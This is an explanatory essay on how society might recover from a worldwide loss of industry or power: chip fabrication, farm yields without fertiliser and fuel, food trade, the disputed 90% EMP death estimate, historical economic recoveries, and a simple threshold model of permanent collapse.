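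Zeloof made his chips without ever having worked in a commercial fab, so a determined amateur can learn the basic steps from published sources. But he bought his wafers and chemicals from industry, and the wafers for his second chip came with some of the most difficult layers already on them. He could also ask experts for advice and order replacement parts online. Someone who first had to purify the silicon, make the acids and build the vacuum pumps would need many more people and much more time.

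Moving from garage to factory production is also a large step. A hundred transistors are enough for an amplifier or a simple timer, while an 8051 microcontroller needs tens of thousands. To keep a country's waterworks and substations supplied, workers would have to make many thousands of identical chips a year, each able to last for years in heat and damp. A garage process that produces one good chip after several failures is valuable for training people, but it could not supply those chips.

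Useful microcontrollers might take 10 to 20 years to make again if no experienced chipmakers survived, and the newest chips could take two generations. These estimates assume society still has electricity, trade and universities. Chipmaking would take much longer to return if people first had to recover from pre-industrial conditions.

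## Could people be fed without industry?

If the world lost its industry for several years, harvests would probably fall by a third to a half. People could still get enough calories if they ate the grain that now goes to livestock and biofuel. Getting that grain from the fields to the cities would be the harder part.

### What farms get from industry

Crops need nitrogen to build protein, but most cannot use the nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser factories combine it with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, at high temperature and pressure. Farmers spread almost 120 million tonnes of nitrogen in this form each year. They also depend on diesel for tractors and harvesters, on pesticides, and on pumps for irrigation. Irrigated land makes up about a fifth of the world's farmland but grows 40% of the world's food. After the harvest, grain needs dryers, mills and trucks, and meat and milk need refrigeration.

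The effect of an outage would depend heavily on its timing. Irrigation pumps stop when the grid fails, and a crop in a dry region can wither within weeks. Farmers spread fertiliser only a few times a year, so a blackout of a month or two in a quiet season might not affect the harvest. In a chip-supply loss, farmers would keep all these inputs until machines wore out. In an electronics loss, they might have diesel but be unable to start newer tractors, which have electronic engine controls.

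### How far would harvests fall?

The most detailed estimate comes from Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They modelled maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across and compared yields in places where farmers use many industrial inputs with yields where they use few. The model has this form:

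ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x describes one feature of a cell, such as nitrogen per hectare, pesticides per hectare, the irrigated share of the land, whether farmers use machinery, temperature, moisture or soil. Each β measures how strongly that feature is associated with yield. Because the formula adds logarithms, the effects multiply. For wheat, going from the highest nitrogen use in the data to the lowest reduces the yield by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides reduces it by 39%. Making both changes leaves 0.55 × 0.61, or about 34% of the original yield.

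The researchers then changed the inputs to what farmers might have after a worldwide loss of industry.

| Input | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Normal | None |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | About 12% of normal | None |
| Pesticides | About 12% of normal | None |
| Manure | From working cattle only | From working cattle only |
| Irrigation | Only where it needs no powered pumps | Only where it needs no powered pumps |

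Manure from working animals would replace little of the nitrogen fertiliser made in factories. If there were one animal for every five hectares, and each produced about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, a hectare would get 8 kilograms. Factories now supply about 75 kilograms for each hectare of the world's cropland.

| Crop | Yield loss, first year | Yield loss, later years | Fit of the model (McFadden's ρ²) |
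|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% | 0.47 |
| Rice | 32% | 35% | 0.40 |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% | 0.32 |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% | 0.36 |

Soybeans do fairly well at first because bacteria in their roots take nitrogen from the air, but they suffer when the machinery stops. The estimated losses for rice are probably too low, because the model has rice yielding over 10% more without pesticides, an odd result that may come from mismatched data. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) repeats the losses for later years almost exactly, except that for wheat it gives the first-year figure of 37%.

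Yields fall most in the regions with the most industrial farming. In later years, they fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania and by about 44% in Europe and South America. They fall by about a third in Asia and a quarter in Africa, with little difference between the first year and later ones. Some areas, including parts of Central Europe, lose up to 75%. Africa's average includes places that depend heavily on irrigation or machinery, such as the Nile region and South Africa, and most African countries would see much smaller changes.

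Moersdorf and colleagues consider the fit good, since ρ² values between 0.2 and 0.4 already count as excellent by convention. But the fit only measures how well the model describes differences between places today. A German field that lost its fertiliser might not yield the same as a field elsewhere that never had any. Farms that use a lot of fertiliser also tend to have better seed, so the model's estimate of fertiliser's effect may include some of the effect of better seed.

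The researchers think the real losses would be larger than they estimated, mainly because they had no worldwide data on seed varieties. Most maize farmers in rich countries plant hybrids and buy new seed every year, because seed saved from hybrids yields less. The model also assumes that farmers could get enough hand tools and animal-drawn equipment and would know how to use them. An earlier estimate, based on preindustrial yields, was a 60% loss.

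### How long would fuel and fertiliser last?

The first-year figures depend on farmers getting nearly all the diesel they need. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's above-ground stocks include diesel equivalent to 147 million tonnes of oil and petrol equivalent to 172 million. Farming used 111 million tonnes of oil products in 2018, so the diesel alone would supply farms for about 16 months at that rate. The researchers reserve the petrol for essential transport.

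However, most heavy trucks, many freight trains and nearly all large emergency generators also burn diesel. After one year of farming, 36 million tonnes would remain for all of them, about as much as the world normally burns in ten days. Governments would have to reserve fuel for farms almost immediately, before people used it up in cars and generators. If some refineries restarted, as they might after a power loss, the fuel need not run out.

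The fertiliser estimate is rougher because it uses one year's surplus production, about 14 million tonnes of nitrogen, as the stock available to farmers. Actual stocks are much larger just before planting than just after.

Once the fuel was gone, farmers would need animals to pull their ploughs. At one animal for every five hectares, farming the world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland would take 320 million working cattle. The world had 1.44 billion cattle in 2014, but few had ever pulled a plough, and hungry people would want to eat them.

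### Would the harvest be enough?

Animals now eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% go to biofuel and other uses, according to García Martínez and colleagues. Chickens, which are among the most efficient farm animals, need about 8 calories of feed for every calorie of food they provide, and cattle need over 30. If people ate all the crops, about 70% more calories would be available.

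A person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day on average. The world's food supply is about 2,900 kilocalories per person a day, so a 70% increase would bring it to about 4,900. The table shows how much would remain after different losses. The 45% row is close to the average loss for the four crops in later years, and the 60% row uses the preindustrial estimate.

| Fall in all crops | Animals and biofuel keep their present share | People get all crops, no waste | People get all crops, a fifth wasted |
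|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1,890 | 3,200 | 2,560 |
| 45% | 1,600 | 2,710 | 2,170 |
| 60% | 1,160 | 1,970 | 1,580 |

With a 45% loss, people would have just enough even if they wasted a fifth of their food, which is about the share that shops, restaurants and households waste now. If animals and biofuel plants kept their present share, the same harvest would cause mass starvation. The table assumes that vegetables, potatoes and other crops fall by the same proportion as the four main ones. It also leaves out the seed farmers would have to keep for the next year, which takes a larger share of a poor harvest.

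Some grain would become available for food automatically, because biofuel plants cannot run without power. In 2022, American ethanol producers used maize with enough calories for about 600 million people. Diverting grain from livestock would be harder. Farmers would have to slaughter most pigs and poultry before the animals ate the grain, then salt, dry or smoke the meat to preserve it without refrigeration.

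### Getting food to people

Even if the world grew enough food, much of it would be far from the people who needed it. *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held* (ASU News, 2026) reports that the Midwest dominates American maize and soybean production, while other regions specialise in processing, ports or rail. The system coped fairly well with floods, trade wars and the pandemic between 2018 and 2022, but most trucks still had fuel and most warehouses still had power.

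Organising the food supply would be a bigger obstacle than the weight of the food. A person can live on about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, so a city of 10 million needs 6,000 tonnes a day, or 240 truckloads of 25 tonnes. If each truck burned 700 litres of fuel on a round trip of 2,000 kilometres, the deliveries would use 168,000 litres a day, less than the capacity of six road tankers. A government that had kept control of its fuel could probably manage this. It would also need drivers willing to leave their families, a way to contact and pay farmers, and people in the city who could grind and cook whole grain with little clean water.

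Without fuel, deliveries over that distance would be close to impossible by road. An ox cart might carry a tonne about 20 kilometres a day, so a 1,000-kilometre journey would take 50 days each way. Supplying the same city would require 600,000 carts on the road at any time, and the oxen would need feeding too. Cities would have to depend on boats, steam trains or trucks converted to run on wood gas, or many residents would have to move closer to the farms. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that farmers could still receive supplies and send out food, and did not model any of these problems or alternatives.

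Stored food would give people some time to adapt. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that the world has about six months of food in storage. If fresh supplies cover a fraction r of what people need, the stocks would last 6 ÷ (1 − r) months, or a year if half the need is still met. Storing several years of food would be very expensive, and Denkenberger and colleagues warn that it would worsen hunger today.

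*Assessing the impact of catastrophic electricity loss on the food supply chain* simulates food distribution in the United States by linking it to electricity, fuel, the internet, transport and workers. If the grid recovered from a cyberattack within weeks or months, people would eat much less, but fair sharing would probably still give everyone enough calories. The researchers tested the model on Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. Those were far shorter than the year-long recovery that leads to famine in the model, so the test provides little evidence of how people would behave by then.

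### What would happen to the food trade?

Countries that import much of their food would be in particular danger. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) applied the later-year yield losses from Moersdorf's study to trade in the same four crops. In their model, a country whose yield falls by 30% exports 30% less to every customer. Most countries lose 25–50% of their food imports. For wheat, the typical loss is 20–30%, though some African and European countries lose 40–60%. Countries mostly keep the same trading partners because the losses are spread fairly evenly.

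A country's people could go hungry even if its own farms did fairly well. Many African farmers use few industrial inputs, but their countries import grain from places that use many. Among the large wheat exporters, Russia would lose less than the United States or Canada because its farmers depend less on fertiliser.

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues regard their results as a minimum estimate of the disruption because they did not model export bans or the loss of transport. In their model, a country that harvests 100 tonnes of grain, exports 30 and uses 70 at home would respond to a 40% fall in its harvest by exporting 18 tonnes and keeping 42. A real government would more likely stop exports, at least until farmers had slaughtered enough animals to free some of the grain used as feed. Even willing exporters would need fuel for ships and power for ports. Sailing equipment on cargo ships could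 help, but fitting it would take time.

All these estimates also assume normal sunlight. A worldwide loss of electronics would probably require a nuclear war, and smoke from burning cities could then darken and cool the planet. When the researchers modeled lost industry together with a moderate nuclear winter, many countries lost 70–100% of their food imports.

### Which foods need no industry?

*Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* concludes that non-industrial methods could feed everyone on Earth several times over. That describes what might be technically possible, but is far from showing that people could organise it in time. García Martínez and colleagues review many of the options. Some of the most productive, such as making protein from natural gas, need working factories, while others are simple but would be hard to expand quickly.

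Cattle, sheep and goats can eat grass and straw, which people cannot digest. If modern dairy cows could live on such a diet, their milk might provide about 8.5% of the calories people need. It is uncertain whether they could, because farmers have bred them to produce a lot of milk from rich feed. Dairy cows would also compete with working oxen for straw.

People can make a protein-rich food from leaves by crushing them, heating the juice until the protein separates, and drying the protein. The process works in an ordinary household, but it takes a lot of labour, the food tastes bitter, and some leaves are poisonous. In Nigeria, crop leaves and other residues could provide enough calories for 4 to 18 million people, or about 2–8% of the population. The upper figure assumes very efficient processing.

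Seaweed can grow on ropes held up by buoys, and people in Korea were growing it on bamboo structures in the 1600s. In one model, production could reach the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie needs in less than a year. But that would take an enormous amount of new rope, which mostly comes from factories, and the iodine in seaweed limits how much people can safely eat. Ordinary fishing supplies only 1.7% of the calories people need and about 7% of the protein. Small boats could continue some of this fishing.

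Farmers could plant food instead of cotton, which takes up about 2% of the world's cropland, and alternate grain with beans to put nitrogen back into the soil. Cuba had to farm with much less industry after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it lost most of its imported fuel and fertiliser and many farmers went back to oxen. People ate much less and lost weight, but there was no mass famine. However, Cuba could still import some food, and its power cuts were long but not permanent.

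No single food on this list could replace half the world's harvest. Eating the crops now fed to livestock would help by far the most, and the other foods would mainly supply protein and vitamins or help places that grain could not reach.

### Would 90% of Americans die within a year?

The claim that an electromagnetic pulse could kill nine in ten Americans appears to go back to a congressional hearing on 10 July 2008. In the transcript, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (House Armed Services Committee, 2009), Representative Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel called *One Second After*. In the story, a nuclear weapon explodes high over Nebraska, and a year later 90% of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are left alive in New York City. Bartlett asked William Graham, chair of the EMP Commission, whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that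 is in the correct range."

Graham said the United States had never lost its infrastructure while it had 300 million people, most of whom could not provide their own food. He thought about a tenth of them, or 30 million, could survive in a basically rural economy. The country had about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could feed more. By 1900 it had 76 million and still exported grain, although its farmers used horses and almost no factory-made fertiliser. However, they had railways, trained animals and suitable tools, which Americans today would have to build up again.

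The modern harvest also makes a food limit of 30 million look far too low. American farmers grow around 15 billion bushels of maize in a good year. If that fell by 48%, and the ethanol figure above is a fair guide to its calories, the remaining maize could feed about 900 million people. Even a 75% loss would leave enough for over 400 million, more than the US population. Many Americans could still starve if that maize stayed in the Midwest or farmers could not harvest it. But then the death toll would depend on transport and fuel, which Graham's comparison with a rural economy did not measure.

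Later accounts made the figure sound more official. Pry (2014) repeated it to Congress. Physics Today's *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic pulse catastrophe* describes a newspaper opinion piece that repeated the claim beside a Lloyd's estimate for solar storms, although Lloyd's was describing blackouts for 40 million people. Power Magazine recounts that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave Congress two estimates, two thirds and 90%, and attributed both to the commission's 2008 report. He gave no method for either in his answer.

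The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* presents the 90% figure as Graham's warning, although he was agreeing with a number from a novel. It also quotes commission member Lowell Wood, who gave the commission's estimate of deaths from a blackout of more than a year as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", and then said that most Americans would die. The death tolls in these statements range from perhaps a tenth of the population to nine tenths, which suggests that the commission did not base them on a single calculation.

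A serious estimate would have to start with how much equipment failed in each region and how quickly crews could restore it, then track food, fuel and clean water from week to week. At the hearing, Graham agreed that a city has about three days of food, but that figure leaves out much of the food in people's homes and the grain in farm silos. There would also be far more food in storage if the pulse came just after the harvest rather than just before it.

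Researchers would also have to model rationing, migration, violence and help from other countries, and estimate deaths from disease, cold and lack of medicine without counting anyone twice. The American food supply model covers part of this, but it estimates how much people could eat, not how many would die. Tens of millions of deaths seem possible if a national loss of power lasted a year with little outside help, but the evidence does not support a death rate of 90%.

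## How quickly have societies recovered from great destruction?

A society that had restored its food and power would still have to rebuild its economy. Some countries have regained their old output within ten years of bombing that destroyed whole cities, while others took more than fifteen years to recover from crises that destroyed no buildings. Skills, government and trade seem to have mattered more than the number of buildings destroyed.

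### Bombed cities in Japan

American bombers burned large parts of many Japanese cities in the last five months of the Second World War. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, followed the populations of 303 cities to see whether the damage lasted. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to estimate how much bombing had changed each city's growth between 1940 and 1947. They then compared that change with growth after the war:

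Growth after 1947 = c × growth from 1940 to 1947 + other influences

Davis and Weinstein found that by 1960, within 15 years of the war's end, the typical city that shrank during the war had regained 105% of the size it lost relative to other cities. However, bombers may have hit fast-growing cities harder, and those cities would have grown quickly anyway. After allowing for prewar growth, the estimated recovery was 76% by 1960 and 103% by 1965, so cities took almost 20 years to return to their prewar paths.

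Government grants explain little of this. They added less than one percentage point to the growth of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960, when those cities grew by 55–96%. Most of the growth probably came from people returning home, since bombing had killed only about 1% of residents in the average city with casualties. But even Hiroshima, which lost at least a fifth of its people, returned to its earlier growth path, though a little later than other cities. According to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, Hiroshima's centre, which the atomic bomb had levelled, regained its former role in the city within five years. In a later study of 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that cities typically regained even their former industries.

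These studies measure each city against the others. If every Japanese city had lost half its people, no city's share would have changed, and the method would have detected no damage. The results therefore show that people rebuild in the same places, but not how fast a whole country recovers.

### Vietnam and Laos

Vietnam is a better test than Japan of whether destruction can trap people in poverty, because Japan was already an industrial country while Vietnam was among the poorest in the world. In theory, a family that has to spend everything on food stays poor because it cannot save for tools or a new ox. Bombing could make a whole district that poor.

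Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 districts using American military records of bombs, missiles and rockets. About 70% of these weapons fell on a tenth of the districts, and the heaviest bombing was near the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam. Diplomats had drawn that line in 1954 without regard to which villages had good economic prospects. The researchers could therefore use a district's distance from the line to separate the effect of bombing from other causes of its wealth or poverty.

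By 2002, heavily bombed areas were no poorer than others and had similar literacy and population density. Their households were at least as likely to have electricity. Consumption had been slightly lower there in the early 1990s but then grew faster. The government had helped by investing more in these areas; in 1985, the more heavily bombed provinces received 50% more per person. The original study placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north, but Miguel and Roland's *Corrigendum* (2023) reports that correcting this changed the estimates only modestly.

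As with Japan, the comparison cannot detect a loss that the whole country shared. Income per person in 2005 was about $3,300 in Vietnam and $8,700 in Thailand, which had escaped the war. Different economic policies surely explain some of that gap, but nobody can say how much.

A newer study, *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts* (Le Thy Ha, 2026), disputes that recovery. During the war, American forces gave each village in the South a security score and rounded it. Villages just below a rounding threshold were bombed more in the next quarter than nearly identical villages just above it. In 2018, people in villages with average bombing had incomes more than 50% lower than they would have had without the bombing, and were over 10 percentage points more likely to work in low-skilled jobs. Le Thy Ha estimates that they lag by 1.3 to 1.6 generations, or roughly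 30 to 40 years.

An income loss that large is surprising, because the same study found no lasting effect on education. Its method also applies only to villages near a threshold. But district averages can easily hide poor villages, so both studies could be partly right. *Collateral Damage* (2024) also found lasting harm in neighbouring Laos. Almost 50 years after the bombing, a region one standard deviation more heavily bombed than another had 7.1% lower output per person. Unexploded bombs still make some Laotian farmland dangerous, a continuing harm that an outage would not leave.

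### Why rebuilding can be fast

Economists usually explain fast rebuilding with a formula for output:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K is capital (buildings and machines), L is labour, and A is productivity. Productivity covers everything that determines how much a given amount of capital and labour produces, including technology and organisation.

Suppose a war destroys a quarter of the capital and nothing else changes. Output falls to 0.75^(1/3) of its old level, a loss of only 9%. An extra machine adds 21% more output than before the war, because many skilled workers have too few machines. If the war destroys half the capital, output falls by 21% and an extra machine adds 59% more than before the war. Such high returns attract investment, which rebuilds the capital.

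If productivity (A) halves instead, output and the value of an extra machine halve too. Investors then have less reason to rebuild, even though the country is poorer. The formula assumes that people can substitute labour for machines fairly easily, so it understates the damage in the first months, when a missing part can stop a factory.

### West Germany and Japan after 1945

Germany and Japan each lost about 20–25% of their capital in World War II, according to *Transition Dynamics in Vintage Capital Models* (Gilchrist and Williams, 2004). Industrial output regained its prewar peak by 1950 in West Germany and by 1954 in Japan. Returns on capital were high, as the paper's theory predicts. During the 1950s, shares returned 25% a year in Germany and 28% in Japan, compared with an average of 15% in six other rich countries.

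The simple theory also predicts that investment will jump at once and then decline, but in both countries it started low and rose. Gilchrist and Williams suggest that firms first bought modest numbers of new machines, which were much better than the old ones, and only later gave each worker more equipment. Both countries had fallen behind American technology during the war and could now buy or copy it. They regained their prewar productivity relative to the United States only around 1960, so they took several years longer to return to their old trend than to their old output.

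The loss of capital cannot explain how far German output fell. In *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008) calculate that output dropped by two thirds between mid-1944 and mid-1945, while the formula above gives a drop of about 9%. West German industry had 13% more capacity in 1948 than in 1936, because the country had built many factories during the war and bombs had destroyed mainly homes.

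Germany's supply of energy and transport failed after Allied bombers began concentrating on power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways in mid-1944. Coal could no longer get from the mines to the power stations and factories, and the shortage lasted into 1947, when West German coal production was still 52% of its 1938 level. West German GDP was 64% of its 1938 level in 1948, then grew by nearly 8% a year through the 1950s, largely because workers and factories that had been producing little became productive again.

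Of all the cases here, this one most resembles a long power loss, because usable factories stood idle for lack of energy. It suggests that output can rebound quickly once energy and transport return, but restoring them can be slow. The coal shortage lasted about two years after the fighting ended, even with extra coal shipped from across the Atlantic.

Econlib gives more credit to policy, attributing West Germany's recovery mainly to the new currency and the end of price controls in 1948. Eichengreen and Ritschl argue that these reforms changed less than politicians claimed and left much of the economy tightly regulated. According to Bocconi University, the economic historian Tamás Vonyó also thinks policy mattered little. In his view, the government helped most by rebuilding city housing and moving refugees to industrial areas, while American Marshall aid was insignificant. He found that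 industry still took a decade to close its postwar productivity gap (*The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder*, 2014). Trustworthy money probably did encourage firms to sell goods they had been hoarding, but it could not replace physical inputs such as coal.

A comparison within Germany supports the idea that how a country is run affects its recovery. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found that bombed West German cities recovered much as Japan's had, but East German ones did not, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*. East Germany had a centrally planned economy, but the Soviet Union had also removed many of East Germany's machines, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of central planning from that of losing the machines.

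### Crises that leave a lasting gap

Studies of many countries show weaker recoveries than the famous examples. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found that output partly rebounds after civil wars but not significantly after financial crises. In its charts, the loss from a currency crisis remained a decade later, and the loss from a combined currency and banking crisis was about three times as large, as the political scientist Chris Blattman notes. However, financial crises often follow a boom, and a trend drawn through the boom years is too steep, which makes the later loss look larger than it is.

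Mueller (2012), in a comment on *Growth Dynamics*, showed that Cerra and Saxena had coded civil wars in a way that misrepresented the wars' effect on output. With correct coding, the average civil war reduced output by 18%, more than any other crisis in the study.

In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Emi Nakamura and colleagues (2013) used more than a century of data on 24 countries to study disasters, mainly the world wars and the Great Depression. Consumption typically fell by about 30% and later regained roughly half of that loss, which left it 15% below its old trend. Governments divert goods to the army during a war, so consumption can fall further than output, and part of the rebound comes from the end of that diversion.

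Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, reconstructed the winds of about 6,700 cyclones between 1950 and 2008 and compared each country's growth after stronger and weaker storm years. A storm year in the worst tenth left income per person 7.4% lower two decades later, in both rich and poor countries. The annual effect was too small to notice, but it accumulated over about 15 years.

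*Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues, 2013), by contrast, found that only the very largest disasters had a lasting economic effect. That effect disappeared when the researchers excluded Iran and Nicaragua, where revolutions had followed earthquakes. They compared badly hit countries with weighted averages of similar countries that had not been hit. They ranked disasters by deaths instead of wind speed, so the two studies do not cover the same events. But their result fits the pattern in other cases, where political breakdown does more lasting harm than physical damage.

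The largest recent study, the International Monetary Fund working paper *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), covers 158 wars that ended between 1946 and 2024. It found that output was about 7% lower five years after a war began. Output recovered only gradually after the war ended, and not at all if fighting resumed. Employment rose while capital and productivity stayed low, although the growth formula suggests that investment should lead the recovery. Firms hired people before they bought machines because they had trouble borrowing and were unsure whether peace would last.

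The table converts these gaps into years of delay, assuming growth of 3% a year.

| Study | Event | Gap | Years behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | Average civil war | 18% | 6.7 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Consumption disaster, after recovery | 15% | 5.5 |
| Hsiang and Jina | Severe cyclone year, two decades later | 7.4% | 2.6 |
| Balima and colleagues | War, five years after it began | 7% | 2.5 |

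These averages are compatible with the German and Japanese recoveries, because a country can regain its old output within a few years and still be below its trend. Germany and Japan also had a lasting peace, effective governments and access to foreign markets, which many of the countries in these averages lacked.

### When supplies or organisation fail

The economies of Cuba and the former Soviet Union collapsed without any bombing. Cuba had bought most of its oil from the Soviet Union on favourable terms, and its imports fell by about three quarters after 1989. Output fell by about 35% in four years, and by 1993 power cuts in some places lasted more than half the day. More than 50,000 people developed nerve damage affecting their eyesight or limbs, which doctors linked largely to poor diet.

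Cuba still had its factories and power stations but lacked fuel and spare parts for them. It recovered through tourism, money from relatives abroad and, from 2000, cheap oil from Venezuela. According to official figures, output returned to its 1989 level around 2005. Outside economists doubt the exact date because Cuba changed how it counted free public services.

Soviet planners told each factory where to send its goods, but this system broke down, and then the country split into 15 states with their own borders and currencies. Russia's output fell by 43% between 1990 and 1998. Life expectancy for Russian men dropped from about 64 years to below 58 by 1994. Ukraine's output fell by about 60% and had not returned to its 1990 level when Russia invaded in 2022.

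Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer (1997) attributed part of the collapse in output to the number of suppliers each product needed in *Disorganization*. Under central planning, a factory often had only one possible supplier for a part. Once planners lost control, any supplier could sell elsewhere or hold out for a better price, and one missing part could stop production. For example, if each input has a 95% chance of arriving, a product with 10 inputs has a 60% chance of getting them all, but one with 50 has only an 8% chance. They found that output fell more in industries with more complex products.

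The official figures probably exaggerate Russia's economic collapse. Some of the lost output was military equipment or goods that few people wanted. Electricity generation also fell by only about a quarter, which suggests that many people were producing and trading without reporting it. But homes need light whatever happens to factories, so electricity use falls less than output does.

The table compares these cases with the postwar ones. The figures are based on GDP, except for the size of Japan's decline and the recovery dates for West Germany and Japan, which are based on industrial output.

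| Country | Main failure | Fall | Old level returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, from 1944 | Energy and transport | About two thirds | 1950 |
| Japan, from 1944 | Shipping, cities and factories | About 80% | 1954 |
| Poland, from 1989 | Central planning | About 15% | About 1996 |
| Cuba, from 1989 | Imported fuel and goods | About 35% | About 2005 |
| Russia, from 1990 | Planning and supply links | 43% | About 2007 |
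| Ukraine, from 1990 | Planning and supply links | About 60% | Not by 2022 |

Poland went through a similar change of system but kept its borders and quickly found customers in western Europe. Its much faster recovery suggests that the length of a collapse depends heavily on how soon firms can find new partners.

Firms can recover quickly from the loss of trading partners when most of a country still works. In 2014, Russia annexed Crimea and war broke out in the Donbas, two regions that had produced 17.5% of Ukraine's GDP. In *Production Networks and War*, Korovkin and Makarin (2020) traced more than 41 million rail shipments between firms from 2013 to 2016. They estimated that, elsewhere in Ukraine, losing partners in these regions would have cut the median firm's sales by 47%, but that new suppliers and customers offset 80% of this within a year. Less successful firms, at the 25th percentile,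 regained only a third of what they had lost. All of these firms could look for new partners in places with power and working railways.

### Skills that disappeared for centuries

Post-Roman Britain suffered a much longer setback. New coins had largely stopped arriving a few years before Roman government ended there around AD 410. Over the following decades, large potteries closed, builders stopped making bricks and tiles, and most towns emptied. Potters in most of Britain gave up the wheel and shaped pots by hand for more than two centuries.

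Thousands of people had practised these ordinary trades, which didn't depend on secret written instructions. Potters and tilemakers had relied on soldiers, townspeople and landowners who paid in coin. Without those customers, they had no reason to train apprentices, and the skills died with the last people who had them. Builders in England began working in stone again in the seventh century with foreign help. In the 670s, the abbot Benedict Biscop brought masons and glassmakers from Gaul, where the crafts had survived, to build a monastery in northern England.

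Archaeologists disagree about how sudden and complete the collapse was. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), argues that the economy became simpler than before the Romans came. Others point out that the decline had started in the fourth century, and pollen suggests that people kept farming most of the cleared land. A mosaic at Chedworth villa in Gloucestershire dates from after 424, so at least one rich household could still hire skilled craftsmen. Pollution in sediment at Aldborough in Yorkshire suggests that metalworking continued there until the mid-sixth century. People who use wood and leather instead of pottery and coins leave less for archaeologists to find and date, which can make a society look poorer and emptier than it was.

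Greece lost the skill of writing for even longer. Its Bronze Age palaces fell around 1200 BC. Archaeologists still dispute why, and the proposed causes include earthquakes, drought, revolt and attack. Almost the only people who could write were the palace clerks, so their script disappeared when the palaces fell. Greeks did not write again until about the eighth century BC. Here too, the skill returned from a place that had kept it, when Greeks adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians.

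Like palace writing, chipmaking is a skill that few people have, and it is of little use without a large organisation to employ them. But today's engineers have far better records than Roman potters did, and governments would know that they needed chips. Chipmaking seems unlikely to be lost for centuries unless the institutions that train and pay specialists also disappeared.

### How far do these cases apply to a worldwide outage?

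Almost every fast recovery had help from places that still worked. Hiroshima got help from the rest of Japan, and Japan could import oil, cotton and machines. In the early 1950s, Japanese factories filled large American orders for the Korean War. Even if Marshall aid did little for West Germany, the country could buy raw materials and sell its products abroad. After a worldwide outage, no country could offer such help until some grids were running again.

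These cases may also be a poor guide to recovery from greater destruction. In *End time economics*, Florian Jehn questions whether Germany and Japan are a fair comparison for a nuclear war, because the largest bombs today are far more powerful than those of 1945. His doubt applies to a worldwide loss of electronics, since the most plausible cause is nuclear war. It applies much less to a power loss from a solar storm or pandemic, which would leave cities standing.

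A power loss would leave more equipment intact than any of the wars above. If power returned within weeks, most firms would still have their staff, suppliers and customers, and output could rebound faster than it did in West Germany. With each further month without power, more firms would close and more workers would leave to find food. The recovery would then look more like Russia's, because the machines would still work but the links between the people who used them would be broken.

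A loss of electronics would be harder to recover from than their price suggests, because pumps and furnaces are useless without their controllers. Controllers make up a small share of the value of a country's capital, so if only the lost capital were counted, the growth formula would predict a small fall in output and a quick recovery. But much of the damage would be to A, which represents productivity, and investors would have little reason to buy new machines until the electronics were back.

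Germany and Japan could also copy better technology from the United States. After a worldwide outage, no country would be ahead, but engineers could copy designs from before the outage if the records survived.

West Germany and Japan regained their prewar industrial output within five to ten years of the Second World War. Russia took about 17 years to recover from the Soviet collapse, even though its grid kept running and it could trade abroad. Recovering from a long worldwide outage in five to ten years would therefore be a good result.

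## When would a setback become permanent?

After a long outage, industry would eventually return, even if it took decades, as long as people repaired their machines faster than they ran out of parts, fuel, skilled workers and public order. If they fell behind, each year would leave them less to make repairs with, and they could lose their industry altogether. That loss would be permanent only if later generations could not rebuild industry.

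### A simple model of the race

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let K be the amount of working industry, with today's level equal to 1. Each year, K changes by:

s(K − m) − dK

Here m is the amount of industry that people need to stay alive. People turn any surplus above m into repairs at the rate s, and a share d of industry wears out each year.

Suppose s = 0.5, m = 0.2 and d = 0.1. If half of industry survives, the surplus is 0.3. Repairs then add 0.15 a year and wear removes 0.05, so K grows. If only a fifth survives, there is no surplus, nobody makes repairs, and K shrinks. Repairs and wear balance when K = sm ÷ (s − d), which is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25.

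| Industry working at the start | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Full recovery in about 2.7 years |
| 0.3 | Full recovery in about 6.8 years |
| 0.26 | Full recovery in about 10.8 years |
| 0.25 | No change |
| 0.2 | No industry left after about 4 years |

The distance between K and the threshold grows by about half each year, whether K is rising or falling. At first the change is so small that people might not know whether their society was recovering. A society that starts at 0.26 reaches only 0.265 after a year, while one that starts at 0.24 falls to 0.235.

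The threshold can change. If rationing and simpler food halved m to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.125, and a society that started at 0.2 would recover in about six years instead of losing everything in four. If machines wore out twice as fast, or people made repairs half as fast, the threshold would rise to 0.33, and a society that started at 0.3 would fail.

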